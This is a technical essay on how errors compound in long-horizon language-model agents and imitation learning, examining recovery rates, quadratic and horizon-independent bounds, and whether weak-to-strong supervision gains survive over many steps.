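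Agents on more realistic tasks also tend to make errors in clusters. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) review whether the evidence shows that one error causes the next. They accept the injected-history experiment and a comparison of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. In that comparison, with model and task held fixed, a tool call that departed from the usual sequence made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. They are more cautious about a result from SWE-agent, a system for software repair, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail, so difficulty may explain both failures without the first having caused the second.

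### Recovery from errors

How often agents recover from errors varies widely between studies. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. Between 79% and 96% of the runs contained an error, and the model later corrected about 19% of the wrong steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors to see whether recovering from one error helps with the next. Agents recovered from 57% of the later errors overall, and from 76% when the two errors were of the same type. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study concerns runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error. But both are well above zero, so assuming that any error is fatal is too pessimistic for these agents.

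Even a modest ability to recover from errors can matter more than accuracy per step. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they show how much of the effect of recovery a test of single actions can miss.

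In weak-to-strong training, a student could therefore gain on its supervisor in a way that accuracy per step doesn't measure. Suppose the student with a 1% error rate now repairs half of its errors before they do any harm, while the supervisor and the ceiling still repair none. Its 50% horizon rises from 69 to 138 steps with no change in its accuracy per step. Conversely, a student that learned to avoid mistakes but not to repair them could do worse on the whole task than a less accurate supervisor that checks its own work.

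### Failure rates on real tasks

METR's data on tasks of different lengths offer a test outside toy settings, although they measure length in human working time instead of agent steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the data fit fairly well if each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, called the half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This rule predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

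Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change with task length. The rate appeared to fall as tasks got longer for every model, and the fall was even steeper for humans. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). If agents' failure rates really did fall the longer they ran, long tasks would erode a student's gain less than the independent-error example implies.

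But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord had warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. Average success is 67% at 10 steps, 55% at 20 and 49% at 40. The decline slows because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then, even though the risk per step stays the same on every task. Judging by METR's figures, tasks do seem to differ this much. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were independent and equally likely on every task, it would succeed about half the time on each.

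Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show whether risk rises or falls during a task, and uses repeated runs to investigate further. If the risk per minute is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If risk rises during a run, both short runs should be more likely to succeed than the long one. This was the case for all five frontier models in the older of METR's two data releases. No model in either release showed clear evidence of falling risk.

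There is less reason to conclude that risk rises than to doubt that it falls. In the newer release, results for nine of ten frontier models suggested rising risk when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did so clearly when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, and that long tasks are not harder per minute. Zhao acknowledges that the results could instead mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Human time is also a rough measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that researchers' guesses of task length were within a factor of four of the true value about 80% of the time. Running the same task at several lengths would be a more direct test.

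The shape of the success curve can matter for predicting how much of a weak-to-strong gain remains, even when the cause of that shape is unknown. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling keep their 50% horizons of 34, 69 and 173 steps from the first example, but success follows the kind of curve METR fits, 1/(1 + T/H), where T is the task length in steps and H is the 50% horizon. This sets METR's slope parameter to 1, close to Zhao's estimates for o3 and GPT-5, and assumes that the same shape holds for steps as for human time. At 400 steps, the supervisor then succeeds 8% of the time, the student 15% and the ceiling 30%. PGR is 0.31, compared with 0.09 in the first example, and the student succeeds about 1.9 times as often as its supervisor, compared with 58 times. On still longer tasks, PGR levels off near 0.25 instead of falling to zero.

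## How small errors can compound in states the supervisor never labelled

The calculations for whole tasks assumed that a student stays more accurate than its supervisor wherever its actions lead. Behavior cloning gives no such assurance, because the student learns only from states that its supervisor reached. The argument that a weak-to-strong gain can turn into a loss over many steps runs as follows:

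1. In the states the supervisor labelled, the student chooses correctly more often than the supervisor did.
2. The student still makes some errors, and an error can take it to a state that appears in none of the supervisor's trajectories.
3. Training puts no limit on how often the student errs in such states.
4. One early error can therefore spoil every later step, and the total loss can grow with the square of the horizon T.

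Pomerleau's 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle, quoted in Kakade and Sun's *Imitation Learning*, warned that a network will do badly without "sufficient variability in its training exemplars". *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the problem. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a car trained on recordings of human driving can learn to brake because it has just braked. This rule is nearly perfect on the recordings, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking.

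### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the argument into a theorem. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator picks one action in each state. If the student disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrator's own runs, then

student's expected loss ≤ demonstrator's expected loss + T²ε

One way to prove this is to follow the student until its first disagreement. Let ε_t be the chance that the student disagrees at step t of a demonstrator's run, so that the average of the ε_t over all T steps is ε. Until it first disagrees, the student is in states the demonstrator would also have reached, so the chance that its first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. The extra loss is then at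 most

ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1

Each multiplier is at most T, and the ε_t add up to Tε, so the sum is at most T²ε. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the sum is about half that.

A run of T steps can't lose more than T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows the student to lose up to one step in a 10-step task and all 100 in a 100-step task. From T = 1/ε onward, the bound is no lower than the maximum possible loss. In a task that is scored only at the end, such as fixing a bug, a run can lose at most 1, and the same proof gives a bound of Tε. That bound grows linearly with T, but it also reaches the maximum possible loss at T = 1/ε.

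Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues report that Ross and Bagnell constructed one in which the student incurs the maximum total loss of T with probability Tε and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) works through a problem of this form with three states. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and another leads to a bad state that gives no reward. The demonstrator always goes to the good state and stays there. The student acts perfectly in the good state but chooses the wrong first action with probability Tε, and in the bad state it keeps choosing an action that leaves it there. Because the first action is only one of T recorded steps, the student's average error on the demonstrator's states is exactly ε.

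With T = 50 and ε = 0.001, this student agrees with the demonstrator on 99.9% of recorded steps. But one run in 20 goes wrong at the start and earns nothing, so the average loss is 2.45 out of a possible 49. If each error lost the reward from only one step, the average loss would be 0.05. The demonstrator would act differently from the student in the bad state, but it never goes there, so the student has no examples of what to do.

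The demonstrator in the theorem can be a weak supervisor, but ε then includes the student's improvements on the supervisor as well as its mistakes. The theorem can therefore bound how much worse the student does than its supervisor, but it can't show that the student does better.

### How large a gain survives the worst case

To compare the student with its supervisor, take a perfect agent as the demonstrator in the theorem instead. Suppose the supervisor errs on a fraction ε_w of steps and each error costs it one step, so it loses Tε_w. Suppose the student errs on a fraction ε_s of the steps a perfect agent would take, and suffers the worst case, T²ε_s. The student is then certain to do better only if

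T²ε_s < Tε_w, or T < ε_w / ε_s

A student that makes half as many errors as its supervisor is not guaranteed to outperform it over two or more steps. In the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues, the error rate on negative reviews fell from 0.11 to 0.04, which would be enough to guarantee an improvement over two steps.

The quadratic gain found in random feature networks would be much more useful. If the student's error is the square of the supervisor's, the condition becomes T < 1/ε_w. A supervisor that errs on 2% of steps could then train a student that is safe for up to 50 steps, and a supervisor that errs on 0.1% could train one that is safe for up to 1,000. But the result is about squared error in a stylized regression and ignores constant factors, so applying it to an agent's error rate is an extrapolation. The student would also have to err on only 0.04% of steps when its supervisor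 errs on 2%, a fifty-fold improvement.

Most tasks make it easier to recover from an error than the three-state problem does. How much of a smaller gain survives depends on how long the student takes to recover.

### On course and off course

Consider an agent that is either on course or off course at each step. When it is on course, it leaves with probability e. When it is off course, it stays off with probability q and returns with probability 1 − q. Each step off course costs 1. Over a long run, departures and returns must balance, so if x is the share of time spent off course, (1 − x)e = x(1 − q), which gives

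x = e / (1 + e − q)

A supervisor with e = q = 0.02 makes isolated errors, because being off course at one step does not make it more likely to be off course at the next. It loses 2 steps in 100 on average. Suppose the student is half as likely to leave the course, with e = 0.01, but never returns to it, so q = 1. The student is still on course at step t with probability 0.99^t, and over 100 steps it loses about 37 on average. Its expected total loss is smaller than the supervisor's for the first three steps, though only slightly at the third, and larger from the fourth step on.

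At first, this student's expected loss grows almost quadratically with task length. Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss, from 0.53 to 1.97. The growth slows once most runs have gone off course, because each further step can add only one lost step to a run.

The result depends heavily on q, the student's chance of staying off course. The table varies only q and keeps the student's e at 0.01. For comparison, the supervisor loses 2 steps in 100.

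| Chance of staying off course (q) | Average steps before returning | Steps lost in first 100 | Long-run share off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 29 | 50% |
| 1 | never returns | 37 | 100% |

The row for q = 0.99 matches an older example from sequence prediction, which Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen (2006). By their formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous output makes about 29 errors over 100 predictions when it has to use its own previous output.

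The long-run share depends only on the ratio of e, the chance of leaving, to 1 − q, the chance of returning. The student leaves half as often as its supervisor, so it keeps an advantage as long as it is more than half as likely as the supervisor to return, which here means a chance above 49% per step.

The example of the student that never returns works only if the student gets lost in different states from the ones where its supervisor got lost. The supervisor is off course in 2% of its recorded steps, and those recordings nearly always show it coming straight back. A student that failed in all those states would err on about 3% of the recorded steps, more than the supervisor does, which contradicts the starting assumption that the student is more accurate on recorded steps. It is plausible that the student gets lost in different states, since any student that beats its supervisor makes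 different mistakes.

### Recoverable errors

The theory has its own measure of how long an error does damage. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the expected cost of the rest of the task, if the supervisor makes every decision after it. They show that

student's expected loss ≤ supervisor's expected loss + uTε

where ε is now the student's rate of disagreement in the states *it* reaches. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because each disagreement costs at most u.

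If the supervisor can return to its usual states within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to T. Opening an irrelevant file while fixing a bug is one such error. If a single action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the quadratic bound returns. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* gives the example of a bicycle that has already begun an unavoidable fall, when asking an expert for the right action is useless because there isn't one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

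A student may fail to recover from an error even when the environment makes recovery easy. If the bad state in the three-state problem had an action leading straight back to the good one, the demonstrator would take it and u would be about 1. The student would still lose exactly as much as before, because it has never seen anyone take that action. The bound with u helps only a student that seldom errs in the states it visits itself, but behavior cloning measures errors in the states the supervisor visits. Algorithms such as DAgger try to close this gap by collecting the supervisor's labels on states the student visits.

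With a weak supervisor, u can also be too pessimistic, because it is defined as if the *supervisor* had to finish the task. The student may be able to finish a task that its supervisor could not, as in the earlier example of the rewrite.

### States the supervisor's data cover

The argument also requires the student to reach states that are missing from the supervisor's data. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the student reaches such states and whether it can match the demonstrator exactly.

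In the "easy" regime, the student's model class contains the demonstrator's policy, so with enough data the student's error goes to zero and no errors remain to compound. In the "hard" regime, the student can't match the demonstrator and also reaches states the demonstrator never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the demonstrator. In the "Goldilocks" regime between these two, the student still can't match the demonstrator, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the student reaches. If the student is never more than C times as likely as the demonstrator to be in a given state, its extra loss is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 3 and C = 5, this limits the extra loss to 15 steps instead of 100.

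*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that exact imitation is often impossible in practice. A self-driving car, for instance, has different sensors from the human driver it imitates. A large language model may well be able to represent a small one's policy, but exact imitation would leave it no better than its supervisor. To improve on the supervisor, it must sometimes disagree with it, and those disagreements can compound.

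Spencer and colleagues also tested behavior cloning on seven standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. With 25 demonstrations of each task, the clone nearly always scored within the demonstrator's range of variation. On one walking task it averaged 5,349 points against the demonstrator's 5,496. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot, at 3,353 against 4,186, with wide variation in both scores. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that engineers of self-driving cars report. The results fit that reading, but they also show that errors need not compound in a task with many steps. They reveal little about weak supervision, because the demonstrators were agents trained to do the tasks well.

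A weak supervisor's data may cover more of the relevant states than an expert's. A perfect demonstrator never leaves the course, so its recordings never show how to return to it. The supervisor in the two-condition model is off course in 2% of its steps, so a thousand 30-turn runs would include about 600 off-course steps, and in about 588 of them it returns at once. A better supervisor that left the course with probability 0.001 would provide only about 30 such examples.

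Roboticists sometimes produce this variety on purpose. DART, a method Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording so that the data include corrections. The student learns the action the demonstrator intended and not the disturbance, whereas a weak supervisor's natural slips go into the training data as actions to copy. Natural slips also show only the kinds of error the supervisor makes, which may differ from the student's. The recordings teach recovery only if the supervisor recovers, which the small model examined in *ReflectPO* seldom did.

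Weak data can protect against covariate shift even when its actions are not worth copying. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated humanoid using only 100 state–action pairs from an expert and a million samples from a policy that scored about 46% as well. Cloning the combined data produced a poor policy. Their own method, which imitated the expert successfully, used the weak policy's data to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then trained the student inside this model to behave like the expert, with a penalty for entering states the data did not cover. The student in this experiment still needed a few correct demonstrations, which someone supervising a more capable system may not have.

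The theory also assumes that the student knows only what the labels taught it. A pretrained language model has been trained on many accounts of failed builds and how people repaired them, so it may act sensibly in states that no demonstration covers. The student in the film-review experiment did something similar on a small scale when it beat chance on reviews its supervisor couldn't label. None of the bounds accounts for such knowledge, so they are probably too pessimistic for pretrained models, and only measurement can show by how much.

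### Shifts that do not depend on the student

Covariate shift also arises when training and test questions come from different sources. Weak supervision works much better under this kind of shift. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether the model's answer was right. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then applied it to five other benchmarks and kept only the weak labels it rated most reliable.

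In one pairing, the supervisor averaged 43.1% across the five benchmarks, and the student, a model with 13 billion parameters, averaged 73.8% before any training. Randomly chosen weak labels raised the student to 74.7%, filtered ones to 80.9%, and correct labels to 81.2%. The filtered labels therefore produced 96% of the improvement that correct labels did, and the random ones 12%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student. PGR measures it from the supervisor and would give 0.99 and 0.83, because the student was far ahead of the supervisor before it saw any labels. The network was less reliable when the format of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

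However large such a shift is, the student's answers do not affect which new questions it faces. Researchers can therefore collect the questions before training, check the filter on a sample, and correct for the difference. But in a sequential task, the distribution of states changes whenever the student's policy does. Filtering might even make matters worse there, because a weak supervisor is probably least reliable in states where the task is already going badly. Keeping only its most trustworthy labels could therefore remove the few examples of recovery.

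The usual statistical correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is circular for an agent, because the weights depend on which states the student reaches, and those states depend on how it was trained. Their method alternates between running the current student in a simulator to find out which states it reaches and retraining it with more weight on recorded examples from similar states. They prove that, in the Goldilocks regime, this brings the loss back to linear growth in T without new labels. The method can't help in states for which there are no examples to reweight, and their benchmarks left too little room for improvement to show whether it works in practice.

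### Drift across turns in language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 measured how a student's behavior diverges from a teacher's during a run. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task and trains to match the teacher's token probabilities on the text the student produces. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The teachers were mostly stronger than the students, so these are not weak-to-strong experiments, but they show what happens in states the student reaches by its own actions.

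Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TCOD* that the divergence rose with each turn on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out through text in at most 30 turns. For the smallest students, it also rose as training went on, while their success rate collapsed. A student with 1.7 billion parameters solved only 0.3% of the tasks, compared with 40% for its teacher. When the researchers limited the student to the first turn or so and gradually allowed longer runs, it solved about 24%, which supports the idea that late turns were harming the training.

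In the same work, a 3-billion-parameter student solved 32% of the tasks after ordinary supervised finetuning, which trains it in the teacher's states, and 66% after on-policy distillation, which trains it in its own. The teacher used for distillation solved 86%. Covariate shift may explain much of the difference between the two methods. But distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every token, which is more information than a recorded action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the states.

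*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports a similar trend. The student's text became steadily less predictable to the teacher as runs went on, and longer training did not fix this. But *ATOD* (2026), also on ALFWorld and with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, found a larger gap between teacher and student in early turns than in late ones, although uncertainty stayed high in the late turns. On a retail benchmark of multi-turn tool use, *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) found that the divergence per token fell by only 0.06 over the first 13 turns, while within a single turn it fell from 0.62 to 0.37.

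Even where divergence rises with the turn number, compounding errors may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the student can't imitate the teacher in later turns or the teacher becomes uncertain in unfamiliar states. Successful runs on ALFWorld also tend to finish early. The teacher succeeded in 86% of runs and needed about 11 turns on average, so the late turns come largely from runs that were already going badly. As with METR's success curves, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a change within each run.

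*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* avoids part of this problem by aligning runs at the student's first erroneous action instead of counting turns from the start, and it traces the drift to that action. This alignment fits the theory more closely, since a long run without an error should produce little covariate shift, while a short run with an early error could produce a lot. A similar measurement on students of weak supervisors would have to score the students' actions against correct ones, because divergence from a weak supervisor may be an improvement. The share of runs that recover in each turn after a first error would then directly estimate 1 − q.

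## What exact imitation guarantees over long horizons

The quadratic bound limits how much damage a given error rate per step can do, but it doesn't cover how quickly that rate falls as the student trains on more demonstrations. Foster and colleagues studied this question in 2024 and got a much more optimistic result. Under conditions that many modern models roughly meet, behavior cloning learns to reproduce the demonstrator's whole trajectories, and longer trajectories don't necessarily require more demonstrations. But a student that reproduces a weak supervisor's trajectories also reproduces its failures.

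### Learning whole trajectories

The result assumes that the student trains with the cross-entropy loss (log loss) −ln π(a | s), summed over the recorded steps. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the student's model class Π contains the demonstrator's exact policy. Finally, the student must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does when it generates text.

The log loss, summed over one trajectory, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would take every one of the demonstrator's actions. The environment's probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect the comparison. Minimizing the log loss therefore means choosing the policy that makes the whole recorded trajectories most likely. Statisticians have long known how fast such an estimate converges.

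The usual measure of convergence is the squared Hellinger distance. If p(τ) and q(τ) are the probabilities that the student and the demonstrator produce trajectory τ, then

D² = sum over all τ of (√p(τ) − √q(τ))²

This is 0 when the two behave identically and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. If the demonstrator always produces the same trajectory and the student reproduces it 95% of the time, D² is about 0.05. With n recorded trajectories, Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

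D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. (For infinite classes, such as neural networks, a count of noticeably different policies takes its place.) With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories, the bound is 0.034. The horizon T does not appear in it. It would come back if the student learned a separate policy for each step, because ln |Π| would then grow in proportion to T.

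If the demonstrator picks one action in each state, the student's expected return is at most 4R × D² below the demonstrator's, where R is the largest possible total reward. The proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree at least once in a run. Suppose one policy acts, and at each step we record what the other would have done. Both would have visited the same states until their first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever policy is acting. An error rate measured over whole runs of the demonstrator therefore also applies to the student's own runs, and the proof needs no separate term for covariate shift.

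This does not contradict the quadratic bound. In the three-state problem, the student disagreed with the demonstrator on 0.1% of steps but at least once in 5% of runs, and it lost about 5% of the reward. If we know only the error rate per step, we have to multiply it by T to get from 0.1% to 5%. Training with the log loss directly controls the fraction of runs that contain a disagreement.

Foster and colleagues prove the same rate for a student that minimizes its number of disagreements with the demonstrator, provided that every policy in the class is deterministic and the student makes no errors on the recorded steps. If an average error of ε per step remains, the lost reward can again be as large as RTε. Log loss is less sensitive to incomplete training, and it also works for demonstrators that choose at random, as language models usually do.

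### Sparse and dense rewards

Theorists call the shortfall in the student's expected return its *regret*. The table gives Foster and colleagues' bounds on regret, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. L is ln |Π|, and L₁ is the same quantity counting only the policies available at a single step.

| Demonstrator | Student's parameters | Sparse rewards (total at most 1) | Dense rewards (up to 1 per step) |
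|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared across steps | L/n | TL/n |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | TL₁/n | T²L₁/n |
| Random choices, worst case | Shared across steps | √(L/n) | T√(L/n) |

Bug repair is a sparse-reward task, so with shared parameters the bound does not depend on the horizon, even if the demonstrator chooses at random.

With dense rewards and a deterministic demonstrator, the number of trajectories needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis. With a stochastic demonstrator, it grows as T² in the worst case, but only as T if no single action can change the demonstrator's expected return by more than a constant.

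### Tests with longer and longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking task, and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They recorded a trained agent for between 50 and 500 steps per run, then trained a new network on the recordings, using the agent's architecture to guarantee realizability. They rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not raise the agent's average score. With the number of recorded runs held fixed, regret on Walker2d was about the same at every length. On BeamRider it fell slightly as the runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples to learn from.

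In two other tasks, regret rose with the horizon, slightly when the student steered a car around obstacles and more when it closed a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the tasks themselves, because closing a longer sequence takes a more complex policy and so a larger Π. As evidence, they show that the size of the demonstrator's network weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with the horizon. Software repair may resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since a 200-turn repair rarely consists of the same 20-turn repair repeated ten times.

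On Walker2d, log loss on held-out demonstrations predicted the student's reward well. Roboticists who work with human demonstrations have found it less reliable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that low validation loss does not guarantee task success and advises testing policies on complete runs. Human operators make errors and differ in style, so a robot's policy is unlikely to match them as exactly as one network can match another of the same design.

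### A weak supervisor in the theorem

Since the demonstrator need not be an expert, suppose it is a weak agent that fixes 20% of bugs and always picks the same action in the same state. The student's success rate then approaches 20%. Foster and colleagues state the result as a limit on how much the student can lose, but the lemmas behind it are symmetric, so the same quantity also limits how much it can gain:

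|J(student) − J(supervisor)| ≤ 4R × D² ≤ 8R ln(|Π|/δ) / n

With a million policies and δ = 0.05, as before, 1,000 recorded runs keep the student within about 13 percentage points of its supervisor, and 13,500 runs keep it within one point. If the strong ceiling fixes 40% of the bugs, the PGR with 13,500 runs lies between −0.05 and 0.05. More demonstrations bring it closer to zero at any horizon, so the conditions that prevent compounding errors also prevent a weak-to-strong gain.

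The student could still depart from its supervisor after training, for instance by always taking its most probable action where the supervisor chose at random. It would then be using a different policy from the one it learned, so the theorem would no longer apply to it. Any other departure must come from an imperfect fit during training.

### When the student cannot match its supervisor

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens under misspecification, when Π does not contain the demonstrator's policy. One would hope that if Π contains a policy close to the demonstrator's, training finds one about as close. They express this as

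D²(student, demonstrator) ≤ C × D²(closest policy in Π, demonstrator) + a term that vanishes with more data

and ask how small the approximation factor C can be. For the log loss, C can grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses a choice between two candidate students, A and B. In a version with illustrative numbers, each task takes 50 steps, and on nearly all tasks the demonstrator takes action a at every step. On one rare kind, which makes up 0.1% of tasks, it takes action b at every step. Student A copies the demonstrator except on these rare tasks, where it gives b a probability of 0.1 at each step. Student B copies the demonstrator perfectly on the rare tasks, but on another kind, which makes up 11.5% of tasks, it gets the first action wrong a fifth of the time.

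A departs from the demonstrator in 0.1% of runs and B in 2.3%, yet training with the log loss selects B because its average loss is lower. All 50 steps of a rare task add to A's loss, which averages 0.001 × 50 × ln 10 ≈ 0.115 per run. B's departures affect only one step each, so its loss averages 0.115 × ln(5/4) ≈ 0.026. As tasks get longer, B can fail more often and still be selected.

A different estimator keeps C constant at any horizon, but it has to compare candidate policies over whole trajectories, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a factor of at least order T. However, their proof covers only students with separate parameters for each step, and it relies on a misfit of 2^(−T), which is negligible on any long task. For the log loss, the choice between A and B shows the same growth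 with a much larger misfit.

Suppose instead that the demonstrator in this example is a weak supervisor whose routine on the rare tasks is a mistake, and that breaking off the routine at any point is enough to succeed. A then completes every task, while the supervisor fails on 0.1% of them. B, which copies the mistake and adds some of its own, fails on 2.4%. Training still selects B over A, even though only A outperforms the supervisor. Rohatgi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their construction. A loss summed over steps penalizes a sustained improvement at every step, so the pressure to copy a mistake grows with the mistake's length.

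### Whether improvement forfeits the guarantee

The inference that improvement and safety over long horizons exclude each other is only partly correct. It combines these results with the misfit theory of weak-to-strong gains. If students improve on their supervisors by failing to fit them, and a failure to fit removes the horizon-independent guarantee, then the same misfit that produces the gain also removes the guarantee. This argument is inferred from the theorems and is not a result in any of the papers.

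A student's closeness to its supervisor cannot guarantee that the student has improved on it. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that, when each state records the whole history, the most a student could lose under any reward function with a total of at most 1 equals the total variation distance between the two policies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of trajectories. A student that fixes 30% of bugs when its supervisor fixes 20% must be at a distance of at least 0.1, but at that distance its success rate could also have fallen to 10%. A larger gain requires a larger distance, which also allows a larger loss.

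The inference fails because losing the guarantee does not necessarily mean losing reward. The worst case assumes that the reward is for exactly the things the supervisor does more often than the student. Under a real task's reward, the student's departures from the supervisor may be improvements.

In the earlier example, the supervisor is right on 98% of steps and the student on 99%, so they must disagree on at least 1% of steps. If the disagreements are independent, the two differ somewhere in at least 63% of runs of 100 steps. Measured by its distance from the supervisor, the student is a poor imitator, and it gets worse as T grows. But it completes 37% of the tasks, while its supervisor completes 13%. The distance grows with the horizon here because the student keeps avoiding its supervisor's mistakes. Whether a departure from the supervisor helps depends on its advantage, as used in the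 performance difference lemma, and demonstrations without rewards do not include that information.

### Unable to copy, or stopped before copying

Foster and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect students:

D² ≤ 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/n + misspecification + 2 × (excess log loss)

The misspecification term is zero if Π contains the supervisor's policy. The excess log loss is the student's training loss per trajectory minus the lowest loss that any policy in Π achieves. Most explanations for weak-to-strong gains on single predictions correspond to one of these terms. If the student cannot express its supervisor's errors, the misspecification term is above zero, and stopping training early adds excess log loss.

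The first term is large when the student has few labels. It also allows for benign overfitting, which Wu and Sahai (2024) analyze in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. In benign overfitting, a model with far more parameters than data points fits even the wrong labels and still predicts well on new inputs.

For Rohatgi and colleagues, misspecified students include small models trained on the output of larger ones. But a strong student can probably represent its weak supervisor's policy, and if so, the order-T barrier for misspecified students does not apply to it. Its departures from that policy would then come from limited data or incomplete training. The early-stopped student that Oliveira and Paquette analyzed departs only because its training is incomplete. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a similar stopping point for a nonlinear network, when the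 student fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the mislabelled ones.

Early stopping does not remove the conflict between improving on the supervisor and being guaranteed to stay close to it. The bound multiplies the excess loss by 2 and not by T, but the excess loss is itself a sum over the steps of a trajectory. Suppose a deterministic supervisor errs on 2% of steps, and the student, stopped early, gives the supervisor's action a probability of 0.1 on half of those steps and copies everything else. The excess is then 0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 0.023 per step. With R = 1 and the other terms ignored, the bound allows the student's success rate to differ from its supervisor's by up to 0.18 on a one-step task. From six steps on, the limit exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, even though this student departs from its supervisor only where the supervisor is wrong.

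Early stopping has a practical advantage over misspecification because the trainer can choose when to stop. As with single predictions, the fit to held-out weak labels is a poor guide to the best stopping point. An outcome score on complete runs would be more informative.

### Copying the supervisor without its slips

A guarantee of improvement would have to compare the student with a better policy than the one that produced the recordings. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove results of this kind for a supervisor that, at each step, follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution with probability η. The student's goal is to match the good policy.

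This is far harder than matching the supervisor. Even if the student knows η and the noise distribution exactly, the number of recorded trajectories it needs can grow like (1 − η)^(−T), and no method that uses only recordings avoids this in the worst case. The factor is one divided by the share of runs that contain no slip. If the supervisor slips on 2% of steps, the factor is about 8 at 100 steps and more than 3,000 at 400. But a student could beat the supervisor without fully matching the good policy, so a modest gain may take much less data.

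Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The supervisor had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. A student trained on this output with the log loss learned nothing, even after more than a million demonstrations. When the supervisor made no errors, a student trained the same way reached high accuracy faster than with any other method tried.

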